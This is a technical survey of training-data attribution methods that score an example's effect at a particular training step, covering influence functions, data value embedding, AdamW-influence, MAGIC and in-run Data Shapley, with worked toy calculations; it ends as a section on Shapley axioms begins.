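# Attributing a model's behaviour to training examples at particular steps or stages of training

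## Training order, training steps and what attribution asks

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples shaped a model's behaviour. Researchers use it to explain single predictions and find mislabelled data, and more recently to argue about copyright and payment for data. Koh and Liang (2017) gave an early demonstration in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They took the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 young children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. They then trained a model on the remaining records to predict readmission, and it misjudged many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the attribution scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large in magnitude as those of the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children had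 pushed the prediction the wrong way.

Most attribution methods, including the one in that demonstration, give each item a single score for the whole of training. But training changes a model in many small steps, and the same item can have a different effect early in training than near the end. Some methods therefore score an item together with the time when the model learned from it.

### Loss, gradient, step

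A model's behaviour depends on its parameters $\theta$, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an item $z$. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that came next. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Moving the parameters slightly against the gradient lowers the loss on $z$.

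Training repeats that move many times. At each step the training program draws a batch $B_t$, which is a small set of items, averages their gradients and shifts the parameters against the average. In its plainest form the procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the parameter update at step $t$. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters from a particular step.

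The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction. This is the curvature of the loss. Where curvature is high, the loss forms a narrow valley and a small change in the parameters raises it a lot, while where curvature is close to zero, the parameters can move a long way and barely raise it.

An *example* is one item of training data, such as a document or a labelled image, no matter when or how often training uses it. A *use* of the example is its appearance in the batch at one step, so an example seen in ten epochs has ten uses. An *example-time pair* is an example together with the step or stage at which training used it, where a stage is a run of consecutive steps treated as one period. The *query* is the test input or validation set whose loss the researcher wants to explain. In this report,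 a step is always an update of the parameters during training. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for one pass through a block of layers that a model applies repeatedly while computing an answer.

### Leaving an example out

The most direct way to find out what an example $z$ did is to train the model again without it. Write $\theta$ for the parameters after ordinary training, $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$, and $q$ for the query. The leave-one-out removal effect is

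$$\ell(q;\theta_{-z}) - \ell(q;\theta).$$

A positive value means that the query loss is higher without the example, so the example helped. Papers differ in the order of subtraction, and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses both orders. For every score below, positive means helpful.

Retraining once per example is out of the question for a dataset of any size. The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought into machine learning from robust statistics, replaces the retraining with a formula. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and let the minimum move. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero. To first order, moving the parameters by $\Delta$ changes the gradient of the average loss by $H\Delta$,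 and the extra weight contributes $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. The two have to cancel, which gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Removing the example altogether amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the slope of the query loss yields

$$\text{removal effect} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

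So an example scores high when its gradient and the query's gradient point the same way, after an adjustment for curvature. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. An example $z$ has little influence if the parameter change that would lower the loss on $z$ would raise it on many other examples, and a lot of influence if that change would barely change the loss on them.

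For a logistic regression model (a simple classifier with a bowl-shaped loss) trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted effects closely matched the effects of real retraining. Koh and Liang also tested a small neural network that had not finished converging, and the correlation was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. In that test, however, they retrained for 30,000 steps starting from the finished model, so the comparison covers effects near the end point and gives little evidence about what an example did earlier in training.

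### Why order drops out of the formula

The influence function has no term for when training used an example. It combines two gradients at the final parameters $\hat\theta$ with a Hessian averaged over the dataset, and the order of the examples doesn't change that average. Two identical examples have the same gradient at $\hat\theta$, so they receive the same score, even if training used one at the first step and the other at the last.

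A toy calculation shows that the effect of removing an example can depend on when it appears in training. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and its loss on an example with value $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. With one example per batch and a learning rate of ½, each step moves $\theta$ halfway towards the example's value. If the examples arrive in the order 4, 0, 4, the parameter goes to 2, then 1, then 2.5. For a query that also has the value 4, the final loss is 1.125. Without the first example, the run ends at 2 and the query loss is 2, so the removal effect is an increase of 0.875. Without the last example, the run ends at 1 and the query loss is 4.5, an increase of 3.375. The two removal effects differ almost fourfold because later steps shrank the first 4's contribution, while no steps followed the second. The influence function, evaluated at the final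 parameters, gives 0.75 for both.

If training had gone over the three numbers many times with a shrinking learning rate, $\theta$ would have settled at their mean whatever the order, and the copies would have become interchangeable. Wang and colleagues point out that the older literature assumes the order of the data doesn't affect the result of training. This holds when the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and training runs until it reaches the bottom. Neural networks meet neither condition, because their losses have many low points and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

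Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts and found that three dominated: retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished model; the small constant that practitioners add to make the Hessian invertible holds the parameters close to where they were; and the model had not converged. Numerical error in the estimate contributed much less. They concluded that the formula is instead a good estimate of how the model would change if it dropped the example while keeping its other predictions roughly as they were. In 2023 Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, proved that a suitable stationary point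 exists near the old one even without convexity, which is therefore less essential than people had thought. But they found no guarantee that retraining would arrive there, and showed that two runs which differ by a small perturbation can drift apart until a first-order formula fails. On their account, influence functions are predictive for only a limited number of further training steps.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study the whole range of models that one dataset can yield under different starting parameters and batches. They recover the influence function as a limiting case without assuming convexity. If the question concerns runs in general, ignoring an example's position in training looks less like a defect in a score. Such a score is still unsuitable for questions about a particular position in a particular run.

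Wang and colleagues note that the datasets for large language models are so big that training often lasts a single epoch, so the model sees each document once. Each document is then used at one particular step, and no later pass evens out the differences that order creates. Training in stages adds a further difficulty. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, consider a model that trains on one dataset and then on another. An influence function computed over both datasets together assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, although the model may have forgotten part of the first.

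### What a score has to specify

Two attribution methods can disagree about an example because one is less accurate or because they estimate different things. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that disagreements in adaptive learning usually have the second cause, and classifies attribution targets along three axes. He designed these axes for systems that generate their own training data, but they apply equally well to a fixed dataset.

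Attribution questions differ in part by the unit the researcher perturbs, which may be an example with all its uses, a single use, or a larger block such as a training stage. Removing an example is equivalent to removing one use of it when training lasts a single epoch, but not when it lasts many, because the example's other uses remain.

Another choice is what happens to the later data. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compared the actual run with a counterfactual run that has the same starting parameters and the same batches, minus one example. A researcher could instead reshuffle the remaining data and average over many orders. A third possibility arises when the model's own behaviour produces the later training data, as in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The perturbed model may then generate different data. Rege calls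 the first option replay and the last recollection.

The remaining axis is what the researcher measures and when. Hara and colleagues define influence at every step of the run, so the effect of using an example once can be different soon after that use than at the end of the run. In the toy calculation, removing the first example has an effect of 6 immediately after the first step and 0.875 after the third.

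| Target | Perturbed unit | Later data | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | an example, in all its uses | the remaining examples, in the same or a new order | query loss of the final model |
| Influence function | the weight of an example, by a tiny amount | no sequence enters the formula | query loss near the final parameters |
| Single-use removal (Wang and colleagues) | one use, at one step | the same later batches | query loss of the final model |
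| Recollection target (Rege) | one use, at one step | new data from the perturbed learner | performance of the final system |

Rege insists that none of the three choices determines the others.

### Two yardsticks

The first test of an attribution method is whether it agrees with actual retraining. Researchers remove examples, train again, and check whether the method ranked the effects of the removals correctly. Removing a single example usually changes a large model very little, while a new random initialization or batch order can change it a good deal, so the effect of the removal is easily lost. *RL-IF*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, reports an extremely low signal-to-noise ratio for single removals in that setting.

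One remedy is to hold the randomness fixed. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the retraining checks resume from a saved state and go through the data in the original order, so only the data weights vary. *LoRIF* (2026) combines this with averaging over 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained one copy of GPT2-small, a small language model, on all the data and 50 copies that each left out a different example, for 2,550 runs in all. The 51 models for each seed shared their starting parameters and batches. *LoRIF* chose the 50 examples at random before any scoring, which guards against testing a method only on the examples it ranks highest.

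*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the second yardstick, the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter draws many random, equally sized subsets of the training set and trains a model on each. The attribution method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs on a query, averaged over many queries. The loss enters with its sign reversed, because a high sum of removal effects predicts a low loss. A value of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order.

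Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models suffice for a stable estimate. Averaging over randomness multiplies the number of training runs. Bae and colleagues (2024) used 100 subsets and retrained up to 100 times on each. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) calls this much computation prohibitive for routine tuning. For models too large to retrain, the software library *Bergson* (2026) instead uses a synthetic set of facts and tests whether attribution can retrieve the documents that entail them.

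The sum in the score is based on the assumption that the effect of removing a group of examples roughly equals the total of the effects of removing each one alone. This can fail when two documents teach the same fact, because removing either one may change nothing, while removing both may make the model lose the fact.

Averaging over retraining runs also makes time-indexed scores harder to test. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains with different seeds for the starting parameters and the batch order, so its ground truth is an average over orders. The test therefore gives no advantage to methods that capture an example's position in training. *RL-IF* also lets the later data change. After removing each of 100 random subsets, it has the updated model generate new data and averages over 32 runs. Testing a score for one use of an example at one step requires a stricter comparison, in which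 the retraining removes only that use and keeps every other batch in its original position.

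## The effect of removing one use of an example

That stricter comparison also defines the quantity to estimate. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, numbered from 0 to $T-1$, and training used the example $z$ in the batch at step $s$. A second run has the same starting parameters and is identical up to that step. At step $s$ it leaves $z$ out:

$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\sum_{x\in B_s,\;x\neq z}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_s)$$

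From step $s+1$ onward the second run takes the same batches in the same order, with the same learning rates, and ends at $\theta'_T$ instead of $\theta_T$. The removal effect of that one use is

$$\ell(q;\theta'_T) - \ell(q;\theta_T).$$

The update still divides by the original batch size, so the other examples in the batch keep their weight. The later batches are the same in both runs, but their gradients differ because the second run computes them at slightly different parameters.

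The idea goes back to Hara and colleagues, who called it SGD-influence. They defined it as the change in the parameters when training omits the example everywhere it would have appeared, which in a single epoch means removing one use. Wang and colleagues considered removing the example at one particular step and called the resulting change in loss the trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence.

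Calculating the effect exactly requires retraining from step $s$ onward for each use. With batches of 16, a run of 20,000 steps contains 320,000 uses, so the effect has to be estimated for all but tiny models.

### The first-order estimate

Suppose the gradient of $z$ at step $s$ has weight $1-\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original run and $\epsilon = 1$ removes that use of $z$. The estimate extrapolates linearly to $\epsilon = 1$ from the slope of the final query loss at $\epsilon = 0$.

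Write $\Delta_t$ for the shift in the parameters at step $t$, per unit of $\epsilon$. Right after step $s$, the parameters lack a push against the gradient of $z$, so

$$\Delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

At the next step the displaced model sees a gradient that differs from the original one by $H_t\Delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on batch $B_t$ at $\theta_t$. The update subtracts $\eta_t$ times that difference, which leaves

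$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeating this up to the last step and multiplying by the slope of the query loss gives

$$\text{removal effect} \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_T)^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

The factors in the formula, read from right to left, follow the order of events. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$ is the gradient of the example's loss at the parameters the model had at step $s$, and it is small if the model had already learned the example's content. The learning rate and batch size determine how far this gradient moved the parameters. The product describes how later training changed that displacement, and the query gradient measures how much the remaining displacement matters for the query.

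Each factor in the product acts separately on each direction of curvature in its batch. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the step multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the displacement, and about half a percent remains after 50 steps. In a flat direction, where $\lambda$ is close to zero, the displacement stays almost unchanged to the end of training. Where the loss curves downwards, $\lambda$ is negative and the displacement grows. It also grows, with alternating sign, if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2.

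Wang and colleagues show that the ordinary influence function is a special case of this estimate, averaged over all the steps at which $z$ could have been used. They assume that the parameters and the Hessian are the same at every step, that the learning rate is constant, and that $z$ is equally likely to enter at any step. The products then average to a sum of powers of $I-\eta H$, up to a constant factor. For a long run this sum is approximately $(\eta H)^{-1}$, so the learning rate cancels and leaves the inverse Hessian of the influence function. The first assumption is far from true of a network in training, whose parameters and Hessian change between steps.

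### A three-step run

A variant of the previous section's toy calculation shows how accurate the estimate is. Its values are a quarter of the originals, and the two equal items are now two uses of one example, $z$. The starting point, the learning rate of 0.5 and the loss are unchanged. Training uses $z$ (target 1), then $y$ (target 0), then $z$ again, and the query has target 1.

| Run | Parameter after each step | Final query loss | Removal effect | First-order estimate |
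|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 | 0.0703 | – | – |
| Without the first use of $z$ | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0547 | 0.0469 |
| Without the last use of $z$ | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.2813 | 0.2109 | 0.1406 |

The curvature is 1 everywhere and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later step halves a displacement. For the first use, the gradient of $z$ has size 1, two steps follow, and the query gradient has size 0.375, so the estimate is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5² × 0.375 ≈ 0.0469. For the last use, the gradient of $z$ is only 0.75, because the model had already moved towards the target, but no later step shrinks the displacement. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.375 ≈ 0.1406.

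Both estimates are too low, by 14% for the first use and by a third for the last. The estimated parameter shifts are exact, because a quadratic loss has a constant Hessian. All of the error comes from treating the curved query loss as linear, which leaves out half the squared shift: 0.0078 for the first use and 0.0703 for the last. A neural network adds another source of error, because the estimate uses the Hessians of the original run, and the Hessian changes when the parameters move.

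### Data value embedding

Hara and colleagues computed the estimate by working backwards through the training run. Their program stores the parameters, the batch and the learning rate at every step. After training, it sets a vector $u$ to the query gradient. Starting from the last step, it scores each example in the batch by the inner product of $u$ and the example's gradient, times $\eta_t/|B_t|$. It then replaces $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$ and moves back one step. It doesn't need to build the Hessian $H_t$, because $H_tu$ is the gradient of the inner product between $u$ and the batch gradient, which ordinary software can compute.

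This walk is cheap for one query, but every new query needs another one. Wang and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that the query enters only at the end. They collect everything in the formula except the query gradient into one vector per use, the data value embedding:

$$e_s(z) = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s).$$

Once these vectors exist, the score of any use for any query is the dot product of that use's vector with the query gradient. The remaining problem is to compute the vectors without multiplying enormous matrices.

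Their first simplification replaces each Hessian with a sum over the examples in the batch. Write $g_t(x)$ for the gradient of example $x$ at step $t$. Then

$$H_t \approx \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{x\in B_t} g_t(x)\,g_t(x)^\top.$$

Wang and colleagues call this the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation. They justify it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, assuming that the predicted probability of the correct answer is nearly linear in the parameters. The approximation is not valid for every loss. In the three-step run, which uses squared loss, the squared gradient at the second step is 0.5² = 0.25, while the true curvature is 1.

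Substituting the sum into the product gives a recursion:

$$e_s(z) = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\left[g_s(z) - \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\sum_{x\in B_t}\big(g_t(x)^\top g_s(z)\big)\,e_t(x)\right].$$

The embedding of a use of $z$ is its scaled gradient minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of all later uses. The weight of each later use is the overlap between its gradient and the gradient of $z$.

A sum over every later example for every earlier one would be hopeless, but the program doesn't need to keep the terms apart. It gathers them into one running matrix, $M_s = \sum_{t>s}\sum_{x\in B_t} e_t(x)\,g_t(x)^\top$. The procedure then goes as follows:

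1. Start at the last step with $M = 0$, since no later training exists. The embeddings there are the scaled gradients.
2. Add the outer product $e_t(x)\,g_t(x)^\top$ of each example in the batch to $M$.
3. Move one step back and compute each embedding as $\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}(I-M)\,g_s(z)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first step of training.

The matrix $M$ represents the part of a use's change to the parameters that later training will cancel. The matrix $I-M$ is the product of all the later factors, so one backward pass through the run yields the embeddings of every use.

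### Why later data shrink an earlier effect

The recursion also explains why an early use often has little effect at the end. Wang and colleagues give the example of a document about quantum computing used early in training. If many similar documents follow, their gradients overlap with its gradient, the recursion subtracts a large mixture, and the embedding shrinks. If the document remains one of the few on its subject, it keeps most of its effect. They distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it had learned. Here the model may know the material well at the end, and removing the early document changes little because the later ones would have taught the same thing.

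In the three-step run, removing the first use of $z$ leaves the parameter at 0 instead of 0.25 before the last step. The last use then moves it by 0.5 instead of 0.375, which makes up part of the difference.

Any later step whose loss is strongly curved along the direction of the displacement shrinks the effect of an earlier use, even if the two examples aren't similar in the everyday sense. The overlap appears twice in the recursion, once as the weight and once in the direction of the later embedding, so its sign cancels. A later example that pushes in the opposite direction therefore reduces the displacement too. In the toy run, $y$ has a different target from $z$ but halves the effect of the first use, just as another copy of $z$ would have.

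The Gauss-Newton form is a sum of outer products, so it has no negative curvature. With a small learning rate, each factor can shrink a displacement or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it, so data value embedding cannot detect when an early effect grows along directions of negative curvature.

### Projection and parallel passes

For a model with $p$ parameters, each embedding has $p$ entries and the running matrix has $p^2$. Wang and colleagues cut this down in three ways. First, they avoid a separate backward pass for every example. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and a normal training step already computes both. The program can therefore get each example's gradient during training and store it as two short vectors instead of a full matrix.

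For large models they also multiply both vectors by random matrices that map them to a lower dimension. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, which make up most of the recursion. In the language-model experiments they kept 1,024 dimensions per layer. They have no theoretical guarantee for the resulting scores. On GPT-2, they compared smaller projections with one of 4,096 dimensions, and the ranking of scores was better preserved than it was for influence functions. Computing the scores without projection was infeasible there, so the test measures agreement with a larger projection, not with the exact scores.

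The third saving treats each layer as independent of the others, so the program keeps one small running matrix per layer. The calculation therefore ignores how a displacement in one layer changes the gradients of other layers in the real model. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that interactions within a layer tend to dominate.

The backward pass is still sequential, so it is slow for a long run. *Influence checkpointing* divides the run into $K$ segments and processes them in parallel. The pass for each segment starts with $M=0$ at the segment's end, as if training had stopped there, and also records the product of the segment's factors as a matrix. Multiplying an embedding from an early segment by the matrices of the later segments then gives the embedding for the end of the run. With enough machines, this is about $K$ times as fast. The intermediate results also give the effect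 of a use on the model at each segment's end. Wang and colleagues used them to follow how influence changes during training, and to explain why influence on the final model falls into three phases over a pretraining run.

### Cost, and a check against retraining

One experiment compared the speed and memory use of data value embedding with those of LoGRA, at that time the most efficient implementation of influence functions. It used a single A100 graphics processor and Pythia-410M, a language model with about 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. Both methods stored about 170 GB of vectors. LoGRA must compute the gradient of every training example again at the final model, which amounts to another epoch. It processed 41.6 examples per second, with a memory peak of 63.6 GB. The backward pass for data value embedding works only on the stored projections,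 and it processed 667.5 examples per second using 0.84 GB. Scoring a query takes the same amount of compute with either method.

The speed depends on recording gradients during training, which takes up to 64.6 GB of memory, so the full method won't work on a finished model without that record. For runs with only saved checkpoints, Wang and colleagues suggest a fallback that treats each gap between checkpoints as one step. Storage grows in proportion to the number of uses, and one epoch over the entire Pile would need about 17 terabytes at the same projection size.

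To test the accuracy of data value embedding, they trained a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using plain SGD. They chose 100 training images at random and retrained for each one with the batch order fixed, removing the image either from the last epoch only or from all epochs. For removal from all epochs, the predicted effect is the sum of the image's embeddings. The scores had a high rank correlation with the measured effects for both kinds of removal, after 3 epochs and after 10. Influence functions, which give an image the same score for both kinds of removal, correlated weakly after 3 epochs and almost not at all after 10. On a small convolutional image model, data value embedding reached correlations of 0.818 for last-epoch removal and 0.682 for all-epoch removal.

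These tests support the unrolled formula under favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues used full gradients without projection and trained with plain SGD, the optimizer for which they had derived the formula. The effect of a use in the last epoch also passes through the fewest later training steps. The lower figure for all-epoch removal is consistent with the effects of early uses being harder to estimate, though the two versions also differ in how much data they remove.

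### When the error stays bounded

Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the distance between the estimated and the true parameter shift. For a strongly convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the bound shrinks with every later step, because the true effect and the estimate both decay toward zero. For a non-convex loss with a constant learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with $\sqrt{T}$, so it is too loose to be useful for long runs.

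Wang and colleagues obtained an error bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps. For a run of $T$ steps, it needs a learning rate of $C/\sqrt{Tt}$ at step $t$, for some constant $C$, and a Hessian whose size falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The gradients must also be bounded and the Hessian must change smoothly. The condition on the learning rate matters most. These learning rates add up to at most $2C$ however long the run is, so with bounded gradients the model can move only a limited distance from its starting point, and it is natural that the error stays bounded too.

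Their language-model runs used a different schedule, in which the learning rate rose for 2,000 steps to a fixed maximum of $3\times10^{-4}$ and then fell along a cosine curve. The theorem also assumes exact Hessians in the unrolled formula, so it doesn't account for errors from the Gauss-Newton form, the projection or the separate treatment of layers.

### SGD as a stand-in for Adam

The largest known problem is the optimizer. Developers of language models rarely use plain SGD. Most use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, as Wang and colleagues did for Pythia-410M. AdamW keeps running averages $m$ of past gradients and $v$ of their squares. At each step it moves every parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt{v}$ and also pulls it slightly towards zero. Under SGD, leaving out an example shifts the parameters by exactly its scaled gradient. Under AdamW, the missing gradient also changes $m$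 and $v$, and because these averages persist, it affects the updates for many steps afterwards.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their formula doesn't extend directly to Adam, but argued that SGD is a good enough stand-in. As indirect evidence, they used Adam to train ResNet-18, an image model, on the highest-scoring fifth of 1,000 images, some of which were mislabelled. It reached a test accuracy of 39.1%, against 35.0% for a random fifth and 32.0% for a fifth chosen by influence functions. This shows that the scores can identify useful data, which is weaker than showing that they predict the effect of removing an example.

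In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested unrolled methods directly and sorted their errors by origin. Some errors arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, some come from the straight-line approximation, and some come from rounding and from hardware that does not repeat a calculation exactly. The last kind was small in their experiments. They judged the optimizer to be the most serious mismatch with the training procedure, since a program can match the batches and learning rates by reading them from the training log.

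Their remedy, AdamW-influence, removes the example's gradient inside the AdamW update and jointly tracks the displacements in the parameters, $m$ and $v$. The backward pass has the same form as before, but its running matrix is three times as wide, and memory and computation triple. Random projection no longer works, because AdamW divides each coordinate by its own $\sqrt{v}$ and a projection mixes the coordinates. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters and, for language models, average the scores from ten such subsets.

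They then compared both methods with true single-use removal in models trained with AdamW. Their SGD baseline is the efficient algorithm of Wang and colleagues. They removed 200 random uses for each image model and 50 for each language model, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. The table gives the results for the highest and lowest learning rates they report in each setting.

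| Setting | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
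| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer raises the correlation in every row and roughly doubles it for the two language models. The largest relative gain is sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.090 for the convolutional network, but both values are too low to be useful.

The absolute numbers matter more for anyone who wants to rely on such scores. Judging by the dataset and batch sizes, each of these runs lasted fewer than 100 steps, while Wang and colleagues' Pythia run lasted more than 20,000. The high correlations also come from the smallest learning rates. AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 80 steps at $10^{-5}$ shift it by about 0.001 at most, and a linear approximation works well over such a small change. At $10^{-3}$, a common setting for small networks, even the corrected method ranks the MNIST examples poorly.

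### Learning rate and remaining steps

With the optimizer corrected, Deng and colleagues found that nearly all the remaining error in the MNIST models came from the estimated parameter shift, and little from the curvature of the query loss. In the three-step run, by contrast, the shift was exact and the error came from the curvature. The error in the MNIST models grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example's use and the end of training. Within a single batch near the end, AdamW-influence ranked the examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates. The scores for early uses are therefore the least reliable, which affects any method that compares early and late effects.

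They also derived a quantity that predicts the error of each score without retraining. It depends mainly on the squared size of the displacement that the use caused, summed over the later steps. Across all 4,992 training images, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. So the uses that displaced the model most tend to have the worst estimates of that displacement.

One response is to estimate an example's effect a few steps later instead of its effect on the final model. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples during training by their estimated effect $K$ steps later and trained on the best ones. For the small MNIST network, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. A larger $K$ captures more of the consequences of using an example but also accumulates more error. In all four of their settings, this method matched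 or beat selecting data based on the full run. The gain in accuracy comes from estimating a different quantity, though, since an effect after ten steps can differ greatly from the effect at the end.

### Exact derivatives through the whole run

Most of these approximations can be avoided with more computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the slope of the query loss with respect to each example's weight exactly, up to rounding. Its backward pass resembles that of Hara and colleagues, but it differentiates the real update rule, including Adam's $m$ and $v$, and needs no Gauss-Newton form, projection or assumption about layers. At each step, the pass computes each example's contribution through that step, and an example's score is the sum of its contributions. A helpful example has a negative slope, because more weight lowers the loss, so the removal effect is minus the slope.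 To save memory, the algorithm stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest.

They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and ask what this particular model would have done with different data. They dropped a random 1% of the training set, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual loss. The linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image model, on the CIFAR-10 image collection, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The agreement weakened as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the slope describes only small changes.

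These results are far better than those of Deng and colleagues, but the two tests differ in several ways. Ilyas and Engstrom check only the total contribution of a random hundredth of the data, summed over all uses, and a good total doesn't show that the contribution of each step is right. Deng and colleagues remove one use at a time. Their method keeps the Gauss-Newton form and discards most coordinates of the language models, and they did not test MAGIC.

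The exact calculation requires one pass through training for every query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes, much less than with older methods, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of queries. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the slope only a little, and many standard procedures are not. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the earliest uses receive no score.

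*MathaMAGICal* tested the method on a harder case, language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, the backward signal grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at every step. Over the whole run that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, too large for the usual number format, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. The backward pass begins at the final step, so the lost scores come from early in training. Clipping the signal kept the numbers finite, but the resulting scores had linear datamodeling scores of only 0.217 and 0.168 on two random seeds, neither significantly different from chance.

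The same method worked over short stretches of training. For a larger model of 152 million parameters, the researchers attributed four separate windows of 100 steps, each beginning at a saved checkpoint, and checked each window with 48 retraining runs. The median score was at least 0.99 in three windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth, where the arithmetic skill first appeared. When they extended a window of the smaller model to 400 steps, the score fell to −0.08, but they also changed the batch size and can't separate the effects of the two changes. A simpler method that multiplies gradients at one checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining runs.

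The growing signal is hard to reconcile with data value embedding, in which later steps mostly shrink an early effect. With exact derivatives, the effect of an early use can grow by the end of training, while the Gauss-Newton form rules that out by construction. The overflow might reflect real sensitivity to early training, or only that a linear approximation poorly describes a change carried through 30,000 steps. The failure of the clipped scores is consistent with both explanations.

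Even the accurate scores describe only one run. *MathaMAGICal* scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the correlations between the runs' rankings of individual blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom propose averaging scores over many seeds to answer questions about training in general, which multiplies the computation by the number of seeds.

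## Credit for the loss change at each step: in-run Data Shapley

The error of an unrolled estimate grows with the number of steps between an example's use and the end of training. A method can avoid this error by measuring how the query loss changes at the step where the example is used. But each step trains on a whole batch, so the method has to divide that change among the batch's examples. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Some of them also developed data value embedding.

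### The Shapley value and its axioms

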